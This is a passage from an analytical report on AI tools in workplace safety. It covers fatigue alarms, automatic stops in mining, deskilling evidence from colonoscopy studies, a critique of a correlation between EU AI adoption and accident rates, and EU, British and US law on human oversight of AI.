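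Alarms alone did much better in the Australian fatigue research. NRMA reports a randomised trial with fleet drivers in which alarms from Guardian, an eye-tracking system, were associated with 55% fewer fatigue events and 48% less hard braking. Another system, Optalert, reduced critical drowsiness events by more than 50%. The researchers hadn't told drivers to manage their fatigue, but those with Optalert alarms chose to nap more often. The fatigue counts presumably come from the same devices that raised the alarms, so the braking figure is useful independent support.

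The difference may be timing. A light that flashes after harsh braking can only affect what the driver does next time, whereas a drowsiness alarm sounds while the driver can still avoid the danger. According to the Australian Automobile Association's *New research delivers guide for using fatigue-detection devices in vehicles*, the features of the most effective systems include alarms that sound early enough for drivers to act. The warning also has to concern the right hazard. In the trial, switching on the car's lane-departure warning did not reduce drowsiness, and the association describes such systems as poor indicators of fatigue.

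Crash data also show a large benefit from warnings. *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020), from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, compares trucks at 62 carriers over more than two billion miles. Trucks with a forward collision warning had 44% fewer rear-end crashes than trucks without it, and trucks with automatic emergency braking had 41% fewer. Automatic braking therefore showed no added benefit over warnings alone, even though braking systems generally include the warning. IIHS had not expected this, because automatic braking does much better than warnings alone in passenger cars. IIHS suggests that the drivers or the particular systems might explain the result. The comparison wasn't randomised, so it can't settle which system is better for trucks.

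There is much less evidence on wearables and on cameras that check protective equipment. *Exploring Human–AI Dynamics in Enhancing Workplace Health and Safety* (Fiegler-Rudol, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 articles. It describes a system that continuously monitors protective equipment on construction sites and a wearable that vibrates to improve working technique. The wearable significantly reduced harmful upper-arm postures, but few of the studies followed workers beyond a short pilot. Better posture and helmet use probably prevent some injuries, but these results don't measure how many.

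Alerts can also lead to changes that don't depend on the driver. Some companies in the Australian pilot used their fatigue records to persuade customers to accept later deliveries, which addressed a cause of tiredness that an alarm in the cab can't.

### Hazards that leave no time to check

Suppose a truck reverses towards the loading bay at 8 km/h, or 2.2 metres per second. If a supervisor takes 30 seconds to check the camera alert, the truck could travel 67 metres in that time. An alarm in the cab avoids most of that delay, but if someone steps out three metres behind the truck, the driver has about 1.3 seconds to hear the alarm, brake and stop. Protecting that person requires automatic braking or an interlock that keeps the truck from moving while anyone is behind it. The supervisor can still use the recording later to discover that people cross there every morning.

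American coal mines have used automatic stops for years. A continuous mining machine cuts coal from the seam, and its operator usually stands close by in a cramped tunnel and steers it by remote control. MSHA's *Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines in Underground Coal Mines* (2015), a rule from the US mine safety regulator, requires most of these machines to stop before they touch a miner. Miners wear a device that warns them with a sound and a light before the machine stops, and the machine can't move again while anyone is inside the stop zone.

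MSHA reviewed accidents from 1984 to 2013 and judged that proximity detection systems could have prevented 34 deaths and about 238 injuries. Training and outreach had helped but had not stopped the accidents. These figures are estimates, and a real reduction is hard to measure when the numbers are so small. *Proximity Detection With Selective Machine Shutdown* (Ducarme, Carr and Jobes, 2015) puts the average at 1.2 deaths a year.

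False alarms are a problem for automatic stops too. If the first warehouse system in the table stopped a forklift at every alert, it would cause 495 needless stops a day, and somebody would soon switch it off. An automatic stop therefore needs a much narrower trigger than an alert. NIOSH researchers have worked on "intelligent" systems that locate the miner and disable only the machine movements that could hit them, which reduces nuisance stops.

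A stop can even create danger. MSHA doesn't require the system to act while the machine is cutting coal, because keeping operators away from the machine could push them into the path of the vehicles that haul the coal. This exemption looks reasonable, since all 34 deaths happened while the machine was moving between places or repositioning. MSHA could make it only because it knew where operators stand and which other vehicles drive past them.

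Automatic stops also fail when the sensors don't detect the person. The mining systems that MSHA had approved could detect only miners who were wearing the device, so the rule requires everyone on the working section to wear one. A warehouse worker passing through a loading bay might not be wearing one. Camera and radar systems avoid this problem, but they can miss things too. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports that systems combining warnings and automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes with other cars by 53%, but those with motorcycles by only 41% and those with larger trucks by 38%.

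People still have to keep automatic stop systems working. On 5 March 2026, a continuous mining machine fatally pinned its operator against the tunnel wall. MSHA's *March 5, 2026 Fatality* (2026) gives no cause, but its advice includes testing the proximity system, keeping it in its approved condition and making sure miners wear their devices properly. The most important human check on an automatic stop takes place before the shift, when someone can still repair a faulty sensor.

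A fleet in which only some machines have proximity systems needs particular care, because a miner who is used to machines that stop may stand too close to one that doesn't. MSHA expected mine operators to deal with such problems in training. When it issued its rule, 425 of the 863 continuous mining machines in American coal mines had a system. *The Future of Mine Safety* explains that suppliers have had to adapt the systems to each individual underground machine, which makes it difficult to equip a mine that uses several brands.

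An automatic stop works only if stopping is safe. A coal machine that stops moving no longer endangers the miner beside it, but a truck that stops suddenly on a motorway because its driver closed their eyes creates a new hazard. The driver has to find somewhere to pull over, and someone at the company needs the authority to let the delivery arrive late.

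## What is lost when workers' knowledge and skill count for less

Automatic stops exist because people react too slowly or fail to notice a danger. But people on a site know things that no sensor records, and they have to cope when the automatic system fails. A firm that relies on AI and consults its workers less can lose their information fairly quickly and, over the years, some of their skill.

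### People as the problem and people as the safeguard

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, blamed 88% of industrial accidents on people's unsafe acts. The figure deserves little weight because he took it from insurance claims and company records, where the blame often falls on whoever stood closest to the machine. But the case for designing out human error doesn't depend on it. Training did not stop coal-mining machines from crushing their operators. The warehouseman who assumed that the driver had seen him made a mistake anyone could have made, and a barrier would have protected him.

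Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, takes the opposite view in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), arguing that work mostly goes well because people adjust to conditions that the procedure didn't cover. He thinks safety specialists should study these adjustments as closely as they study accidents. He and others call the way people actually do a job "work as done", to distinguish it from the written procedure. Trade unions have long known how much the two differ. In a work-to-rule, employees follow every procedure exactly, and output drops.

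Hollnagel also helped to found resilience engineering, which studies how organisations keep working safely when something unexpected happens. The consultant Shawn Galloway applies a similar idea to AI in *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026). He writes that a safety system needs to be able to prevent mistakes and to recover from them, and that investment in AI may strengthen prevention while weakening recovery. He gives no data for this, but he identifies a drawback that a firm could easily overlook when it buys a camera system.

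Accident records can't settle the dispute. Investigators usually find that somebody did something wrong, but hardly anyone files a report when a driver notices a pedestrian and brakes in time. Software trained on such records will have many examples of people failing and few of people preventing harm.

Each view is right about a different kind of situation. A truck reversing towards someone is easy to foresee and leaves no time to think, so an automatic brake is the better safeguard. No procedure covers a delivery that arrives at the wrong bay with a broken tail lift, so somebody has to work out what to do. Even the rules for automatic stops in coal mines depended on knowing where operators really stand.

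### From a near miss to a changed risk assessment

Suppose someone on an errand to the personnel office walks behind a reversing truck, and the driver brakes hard and nobody gets hurt. For this near miss to change the risk assessment, the driver has to think it is worth reporting and expect no trouble for reporting it. Whoever takes the report has to write down why the person was there, because "pedestrian in reversing area" leaves that out. Somebody then has to notice that other drivers have reported the same thing, and the manager responsible has to reopen the assessment. The information can get lost at any of these steps.

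A camera is much better at recording how often people cross behind the trucks, because it can capture crossings that drivers were too busy or too embarrassed to report. It might reveal that 40 people a day walk there, but the footage doesn't show why. A manager who has only the count will probably tell people to stay out of the yard. If the manager asks why they cross, he or she will hear about the errand and may move the walking route instead.

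Workarounds are harder to learn about, because a worker who reports one is admitting to breaking a rule. Suppose the procedure requires a banksman for every reversing truck, but two trucks arrive together and the site has only one banksman. One driver asks a loader to watch the back of the truck. An AI that drafts the assessment from the written procedure will list the banksman as a control and leave out the loader. A camera system may correctly flag the loader for standing in a forbidden area without detecting the underlying problem, a shortage of banksmen. If the supervisor reprimands the loader, the next driver may reverse with nobody watching.

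Automated monitoring could also make people less willing to speak up. Employers that collect data to prevent stress or injury can also use it to judge performance, and workers often can't tell whether their employer does. The truck drivers in the Australian pilot had learned to stay just inside the alert thresholds. People who feel watched in this way will probably also report fewer of their own near misses, but studies that compare reporting before and after a firm installs monitoring are hard to find. Even a clear drop in reports would be hard to interpret, since it could reflect fewer near misses or less willingness to report them.

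The effect could be the opposite in a firm where nobody reported anything before. A supervisor who already has the footage can ask what happened without anyone having to confess, provided the answer doesn't lead to punishment.

### Workers who had a say in the system

Objections usually reach management through supervisors, safety committees or elected representatives. Molina, Caprile and colleagues (2024), in *Worker participation and representation*, a study commissioned by EU-OSHA, examine how this works when the employer uses AI-based worker management. Their main concern is psychosocial risk, meaning features of work such as pace, surveillance and lack of control that can damage health. Representatives can tell managers about risks that managers don't see, but three things get in their way:

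- The software blends into ordinary work, so people may not notice it or realise what it does with their data.
- Its workings are often a trade secret, and representatives may lack the training to understand them anyway.
- The employer may be too powerful to need an agreement, especially in small firms and delivery platforms with little or no worker representation.

Worker representatives can influence how a safety system is used, as they did at a Swedish mining company. After an incident in 2013 trapped 22 workers underground without killing anyone, the company decided to install a Wi-Fi system that tracks people's positions and guides them out in an emergency. The unions supported the aim but didn't want managers to use the data to time breaks or measure individual productivity. Local agreements made the data anonymous and allowed only designated supervisors to match a tag to a name, and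 only in an emergency such as a fire. The system remained just as useful for rescue, and workers had less reason to resent it or leave their tags behind.

The unions had less influence over the same company's remotely operated vehicles, which the employer could introduce without negotiating. They gained influence only because the company wanted night shifts, which required a local agreement. The vehicles did make the work safer by keeping people out of dangerous areas.

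A Danish manufacturer introduced cobots, robots that work close to people, and some carried tools such as screwdrivers. Workers complained that the cobots were dangerous when moving along the line, and management decided to use them for fewer tasks and in a more controlled environment. Risk assessments need this kind of information, which in this case came from the people working next to the cobots.

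The Danish company also used smartwatches to allocate tasks. Management first agreed a plan with the workers' representatives, and a few volunteers then tested the watches and reported back to management, the shop steward and the safety representatives. Some workers found the watches stressful, so the company extended their use slowly and only to people willing to wear them. Despite this participation, workers knew little about what data the watches collected or how management used the data. Molina and colleagues suggest that a history of cooperation made workers trust the employer, which gives representatives less reason to check.

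In Spain, two small delivery cooperatives let riders refuse the system's instructions. A member acting as dispatcher assigns deliveries using open-source software. The cooperatives do not penalize riders for declining orders or for justified delays, and nobody may cycle for more than three hours a day. On many commercial platforms, by contrast, a low customer rating can mean fewer orders and worse shifts. One cooperative had seven workers and the other about 27, so the dispatcher presumably knew most of them. A platform with thousands of riders would find this hard to copy, but it could adopt the three-hour limit and drop the penalties.

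Molina and colleagues assembled these cases mostly from earlier research and documents, and give no injury figures. The miners and factory workers had strong unions, and many of the riders were co-owners. The cases therefore show that participation can improve how a firm uses the technology, but they don't show how much it reduces harm or what happens where workers have little power. A study by Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, cited in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (Schulte, Kander and colleagues, 2026), found that AI-related hazards were addressed more often where workers had expertise or a strong position in the labour market. Assessments may therefore miss the most information from the workers with the least power.

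Lack of expertise is easier to fix than lack of power. At Merck in Germany, the works council (the employees' elected body) could not handle digitalisation alone, so management and the council agreed to create and train working groups that include employees from outside the council.

### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Firms can also lose the ability to work without the AI. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, she wrote, but leave the operator to do whatever they couldn't automate. The operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Skills deteriorate without practice, so someone who once ran the plant well by hand may have lost some of that skill when the alarm sounds. The job also requires more skill than before,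 because something has already gone wrong.

Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of an automated plant often do well because they learned the job by hand, which their successors didn't. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Similarly, a reviewer whose AI finds 95% of hazards gets little practice at finding the rest, and a junior colleague may never learn how.

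Some experiments on learning fit her argument. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, describes a trial in schools with almost 1,000 pupils. Those with unrestricted use of a GPT-4 tutor got practice grades 48% higher, but once they lost it, they scored 17% lower in exams than pupils who had never had it. In another trial, 52 developers learned a new programming library, and those who had AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for the others. According to the review, people who have just lost a tool may do badly because they are less motivated or haven't adapted, and little is known about how long the effects last.

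The review distinguishes handing over a task from handing over the practice that builds a skill. A safety adviser who lets AI format a report probably loses nothing important, but one who lets it list the hazards gives up the part of the job that teaches people to spot them. This is a serious loss for a junior adviser, and firms that plan to use AI to make up for retiring staff may not notice it until those staff have left.

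### Two colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence on experienced people comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without these marks. They compared the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after.

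Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At their old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients.

That is a worrying result, but the study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists the main objections. The patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they may have hurried rather than lost skill. If skill had declined, one would also expect the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths to fall, but neither fell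 significantly. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), so the differences they measured don't explain it, though unmeasured changes still could.

The results of a Norwegian trial are more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, so the percentages in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

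| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | not part of this comparison | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced, Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI. The inexperienced doctors did better while using it, but their later results were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, in a model that allowed for differences between individual doctors), so they don't seem to have learned much from it. Three of them examined only 14 to 25 patients each in the last phase, and all of them gained experience over roughly a year and a half, both of which could hide a loss of skill.

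The experienced group is the fairer comparison with the Polish study, but its result is too imprecise to rule out a drop nearly as large. The odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, detection would have fallen from 28% to about 23%. The AI also brought these doctors no measurable benefit while they had it, so perhaps they paid it little attention and had not come to rely on it.

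Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on other patients during the same months. If both results are right, the decline may disappear once people get back into practice. That would be good news for a hospital that plans to remove its AI, but most employers plan to keep theirs. A safety adviser who reviews AI drafts on most days and occasionally assesses an unfamiliar site alone is in a similar position to the Polish doctors, and a lapse would do the most damage at those unfamiliar sites.

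But Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, though doctors also improve with three years of practice, so the effect of AI is hard to isolate.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes a study that could settle more of these questions. Researchers would measure people's skill, introduce the AI to teams at random, track how much each team practises and how much it relies on the AI, and then test everyone without the AI on cases with known errors. Safety departments could take part fairly easily, because an assessor can look for planted hazards in a mock workplace without endangering anyone.

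Workers' own accounts suggest that they can also lose confidence. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who used an AI planning tool called RadPlan described weaker manual planning and checking. A physicist said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." When staff discussed the loss of skill, one participant objected, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Several then recalled near misses that they had never connected with fading skills. This evidence comes from recollection rather than measurement, but a firm that records near misses without asking about skill would not have found the connection.

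### What is known about safety professionals

No published study seems to have tested whether safety professionals get worse at finding hazards after using AI, partly because few have used it for long. Risk & Insurance describes a 2025 survey of American safety professionals in which the vast majority had not reached the implementation stage. In Britain, HSM's *AI over-reliance risk grows, warn safety experts* (2026) reports on a training provider's survey in which only one in ten respondents said they actively used AI, while 29% were at the pilot stage. The evidence therefore does not yet support warnings that safety skills are already fading.

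Colonoscopy is also an imperfect guide to safety advisers' work, because a doctor has to spot a small shape on a moving image within seconds, while an adviser has hours and can ask questions. The ability to get a loader to talk about workarounds may fade more slowly than the ability to spot such shapes, or hardly at all. If AI takes over the typing and the adviser spends the saved hours on site, the adviser's skill could even improve, but that depends mostly on what the manager does with those hours.

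The review by Schulte and colleagues, written with researchers from NIOSH, gives the broadest picture of the literature. They began with 25,925 search results, read 622 sources in full and kept 216 that described possible hazards of AI to workers. They sorted these into 14 categories, from physical injury to job loss and surveillance.

| Hazard category | Sources | Of which primary research |
|---|---|---|
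| Job loss and reduced economic mobility | 120 | 40 |
| Stress, fatigue and more intense work | 99 | 52 |
| Loss of agency, autonomy and workers' voice | 93 | 33 |
| Dependence on AI and deterioration of skills | 35 | 9 |
| Physical injury | 27 | 11 |

Only nine of the 35 sources on skill loss were primary research, and the others mostly discuss or summarise other people's work. Schulte and colleagues say that the counts measure how much people have written about a hazard, not how dangerous it is. Physical injury has the fewest sources of any category in this table, but that doesn't mean an injury from a robot arm matters less than a loss of autonomy.

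The lead author had also drawn up the 14 categories before the formal search, which neither added nor removed any. The search could show that each category had some support, but it was less suited to finding hazards nobody had thought of. The review left out work that dealt only with AI's benefits, so it can't show whether AI does workers more harm than good. Schulte and colleagues describe most of the studies as anticipatory, inferential, reflective or speculative. Fewer than half of the studies proposed any way to control the hazards, and almost nobody had tested the proposals.

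### AI adoption and accident rates across the EU

The review by Schulte and colleagues cites a correlation of 0.717 between AI adoption by businesses and workplace accident rates across EU countries, a figure that could easily mislead a hurried reader. It comes from *Conflict Management in Organizations Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (Verdes, Mironescu and colleagues, 2025), which compared the 27 member states in 2021. The paper measured adoption as the share of non-financial firms with at least ten employees that used AI, and accident rates as the number of accidents per 100,000 workers that led to at least four days' absence.

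The calculation is correct, although the paper's table gives it the wrong name. The text describes Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the countries on the two measures, while the table says Pearson. With $d$ as the difference between a country's two ranks and $n = 27$ countries, Spearman's formula gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 926}{27 \times 728} \approx 0.717$$

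Pearson's coefficient, which uses the values themselves, would be about 0.68.

The accident figures are hard to compare between countries. Romania recorded 36 accidents per 100,000 workers and Denmark 3,053, but Danish workplaces can't plausibly be 85 times as dangerous. Danish employers and workers far more likely report a much larger share of their accidents, perhaps because reporting brings compensation or because inspectors insist on it. Verdes and colleagues acknowledge that reporting differs between countries. If richer countries with stronger institutions both report more accidents and adopt AI sooner, recorded accidents and AI adoption will rise together even if AI causes no accidents.

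Dividing the countries by when they joined the EU gives some support to this explanation.

| Countries | Average share of firms using AI | Average recorded accidents per 100,000 workers | Rank correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 that joined before 2004 | 10.3% | 1,617 | 0.22 |
| 13 that joined in 2004 or later | 5.0% | 510 | 0.45 |

The correlation is much weaker within the older members and within the newer members, and with so few countries in each group, either correlation could be due to chance. Much of the overall correlation of 0.717 therefore reflects the difference between the two groups, which also differ in wages, industries, inspection and insurance. The Netherlands used nearly twice as much AI as Portugal and recorded an accident rate about a third as high.

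Even if the accident records were perfect, the data wouldn't show whether the accidents happened in firms that used AI. In Denmark, 76% of the firms counted did not use it. Inferring what happens inside firms from national averages is known as the ecological fallacy. The AI figure also covers any use, so a firm that uses AI to translate its website counts the same as one that uses it to direct forklifts. Verdes and colleagues note that the correlation doesn't prove causation and that AI may be more common in industries that were already dangerous.

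Schulte and colleagues also cite a European study in which exposure to AI-based supervision or control was associated with higher odds of reporting accidents and injuries. This evidence is more relevant because it concerns a particular use of AI. But employers may supervise dangerous jobs more closely, and closer supervision may reveal more accidents. There is no good evidence that AI reduces accidents and injuries either. *Do occupational health and safety tools that utilize artificial intelligence* (2025), a systematic review, describes the outcome data on such tools as minimal.

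The same reporting problem exists inside a single firm. If one department reports every cut finger and another doesn't, a model trained on the firm's accident reports will rate the first as more dangerous, and a safety adviser who follows the model's scores will spend the day there.

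## What the law requires of the overseer, and who answers for an error

If a safety adviser goes to the wrong department because of a model's scores, the employer is still responsible for whatever the adviser misses elsewhere. In the EU, this follows from Framework Directive 89/391, the 1989 law on which member states base their workplace safety rules. The directive makes employers responsible for safety in every aspect of the work and requires them to evaluate the risks and keep an assessment of them.

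### Existing safety law and bought-in software

Under the Directive, an employer who brings in outside specialists to help with prevention remains fully responsible. The rule is much older than today's AI, but if hiring a safety engineer doesn't transfer the duty, buying software can hardly do so.

Employers must also consult workers or their representatives on safety questions, including how new technology will affect their safety and health. A firm that wants hazard cameras at its loading bay therefore has to ask the people who work there while it is still planning. Workers have no veto, but they can tell the firm things it may not know, such as that staff cross the yard to reach the personnel office.

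The Directive doesn't specify who must write the first draft of an assessment. If an inspector sees people crossing behind reversing trucks and the assessment doesn't mention them, the case against the employer is the same whether a manager or an AI wrote the assessment. That makes liability fairly simple, but it doesn't establish how carefully a manager should review an AI draft.

British law works in much the same way. Employers must make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment, and HSE says existing law covers AI. It expects employers to assess uses of AI that affect health and safety and to control the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. British safety law seems to have no separate rule on how a person must oversee an AI tool.

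American law has fewer written requirements. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Some OSHA standards require a hazard assessment, but no general rule does, and OSHA doesn't appear to have issued a standard on AI. An AI tool could strengthen a case against an employer, because an alert that nobody acted on is evidence that the employer knew about the hazard.

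The Spanish government approved a draft reform of its law on occupational risk prevention on 28 April 2026. *Claves del Anteproyecto de Reforma de la Ley de Prevención* (Observatorio de Recursos Humanos, 2026) describes the draft as a move from compliance on paper to real operational management. That aim fits the problem of nominal oversight well, but it is unclear whether the draft addresses algorithms, and in July it was still a preliminary bill. Spanish law already entitles works councils to know the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions.

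### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has rules about the overseer only for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the oversight duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. In a workplace the deployer is normally the employer.

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version of the provision as it stood in July 2026, lists what the design must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

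- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it, with a button or something similar that brings it to a safe state

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that it endangers people. Before using it at work, they must inform the affected workers and their representatives. The Framework Directive remains the stronger basis for workers who want a say, because it requires employers to consult them and not only inform them.

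Together the two articles cover most of what makes oversight meaningful, but neither explicitly requires that the overseer have enough time. "Support" could include time, but an employer could also read it as only technical help. The Framework Directive does require that workers whom the employer designates for prevention have adequate time for the task and suffer no disadvantage for doing it. However, a line manager who approves AI drafts between other duties may not be a designated worker.

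The rule on automation bias is unusual because laws rarely name a particular psychological bias. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty is hard to enforce. Making people aware of the bias is a weak remedy in any case. In Skitka's experiments, explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omissions. A provider might comply by putting a warning in the manual, which won't help a manager who has to approve twelve drafts in a morning.

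Employers may also find it hard to prove they have complied. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, firms often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person could recognise a wrong output.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on recruitment software built around another company's language model. They found that even a vendor may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show compliance, which makes meaningful oversight harder for the deployer. They studied hiring, but a safety vendor that builds on someone else's model has the same problem.

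### Later dates and exempt systems

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include worker management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

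Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a vendor puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers identical units sold later. A firm could therefore buy a worker-scoring product in 2029 that doesn't have to meet Article 14, if the vendor launched it in 2027 and hasn't significantly changed its design. AI products change often, so the exemption will often depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

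Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, even for ordinary AI tools such as those that draft risk assessments. Until July 2026 they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they could. Under the amended text, they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual, so a short course would probably be enough.

### Which safety tools are high-risk

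A workplace tool can be high-risk because of what it does to individual workers. Annex III, as given in Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted*, covers systems that make decisions affecting the terms of work, promotion or dismissal, that allocate tasks by individual behaviour or traits, or that monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour. A tool can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that needs an outside conformity assessment.

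The Commission published draft guidelines on these categories on 19 May 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the category for monitoring performance and behaviour does not cover monitoring for health and safety reasons. The table applies the Act and the draft to common safety tools. This reading is an interpretation, and the final guidelines or a court could differ.

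| Tool | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that drafts a site risk assessment | Not high-risk | It doesn't evaluate individuals and isn't part of a regulated product |
| Model that scores tasks or sites for injury risk | Not high-risk | The score isn't about a person |
| Camera that detects drowsy drivers, used only for safety | Not high-risk as worker management | The draft guidelines leave out safety monitoring |
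| The same camera, with results used in appraisals | High-risk | It now evaluates individual behaviour |
| Software that assigns loading work by each worker's past behaviour | High-risk | It allocates tasks by individual behaviour |
| AI that brakes a forklift | High-risk, but under machinery law | It is a safety component of a machine |

The examples in the European Commission's *Employment* guidance fit this reading, although few if any of them are safety tools. The guidance treats a scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality and declined shifts as high-risk, but not a system that checks parcels for labelling and routing errors and alerts only the employee in charge.

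Adding human oversight doesn't take a tool out of the high-risk class. One of the Commission's examples is a ride-hailing platform whose software sets drivers' pay. Human oversight "exists formally", but in practice the algorithm alone determines pay and appeals rarely change anything. The Commission counts this system as high-risk, so it considers what the reviewer changes as well as whether a reviewer exists.

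Under this classification, the AI Act applies its full set of oversight rules to software that distributes shifts but sets none for a manager who reviews an AI draft, even though a draft that omits the people behind the reversing trucks could contribute to a death. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57* explains that the employment category exists because such systems can affect careers, livelihoods and workers' rights. Physical safety at work already has its own law. That division is reasonable, but the older law contains nothing about automation bias or overriding an AI.

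### The gap for AI in machines

The high-risk rules do not apply directly to the forklift brake, because the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from their direct scope. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation that take effect by 2 August 2028.

In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) calls the result a "two-year limbo". It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes and leaves no record showing why. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, takes a calmer view. Its *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, and that the Machinery Regulation's basic safety requirements will apply in full from 20 January 2027.

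The ETUC is right that nobody yet knows what the new requirements will be. But "limbo" exaggerates the delay, because the high-risk rules for other regulated products don't start until August 2028 either. They were originally due to start in August 2027, so the delay for machinery is about a year if the Commission finishes on time. The ETUC also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude such forklift brakes. The current definition still covers them because it includes any component whose failure endangers people.

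The Commission has to carry over Article 14 of the AI Act, on design, but not Article 26, which contains the duty to appoint a competent overseer. This is understandable, since machinery law deals mainly with manufacturers, but it means that the duty won't cover the forklift. The employer will have to work out from general safety law who should check the brake and how.

### When a safety tool becomes surveillance

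The drowsiness camera changed status in the table with no change to its hardware. EU-OSHA's *Enhancing worker health and safety through AI-driven systems* (April 2026) examines this kind of ambiguity and stresses that a tool can comply with the AI Act and still be unlawful at work, for example because it breaks data protection law or a national rule on monitoring. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act, which lets member states adopt rules more favourable to workers.

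The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *AI Act & AI Systems for Occupational Health and Safety* is a summary of the EU-OSHA paper by the same researchers. It calls the distinction between a permitted safety tool and prohibited surveillance often "razor-thin", and ends with open questions for public debate.

According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the Act prohibits systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice patterns, unless they serve medical or safety purposes. The ban has applied since February 2025. It covers a camera that looks for anger or boredom, unless the employer can show a real safety purpose. It does not cover a camera that looks for closing eyelids, because fatigue and pain count as physical states rather than emotions.

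Employers can't qualify for the exception just by calling an emotion-recognition system a safety tool. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets the exception narrowly and does not accept general monitoring of stress at work or systems that look for burnout. A system that does qualify is still high-risk under Annex III.

The overseer of these tools has to check both whether the alerts are right and how the firm uses the data. The Swedish mining company's agreement is a good model. It let only designated supervisors match a tag to a name, and only in an emergency, so anyone can tell when somebody has broken it. A promise to use data "for safety purposes" is much harder to check.

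### When a human step is too thin to count

Data protection law has dealt with nominal oversight for longer than the AI Act has. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions apply, for instance when the person has explicitly consented, but even then the person can usually demand that a human look at the case.

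Under EU guidelines from 2018, an employer cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". Oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This standard is close to the definition of meaningful oversight and predates the AI Act by six years.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

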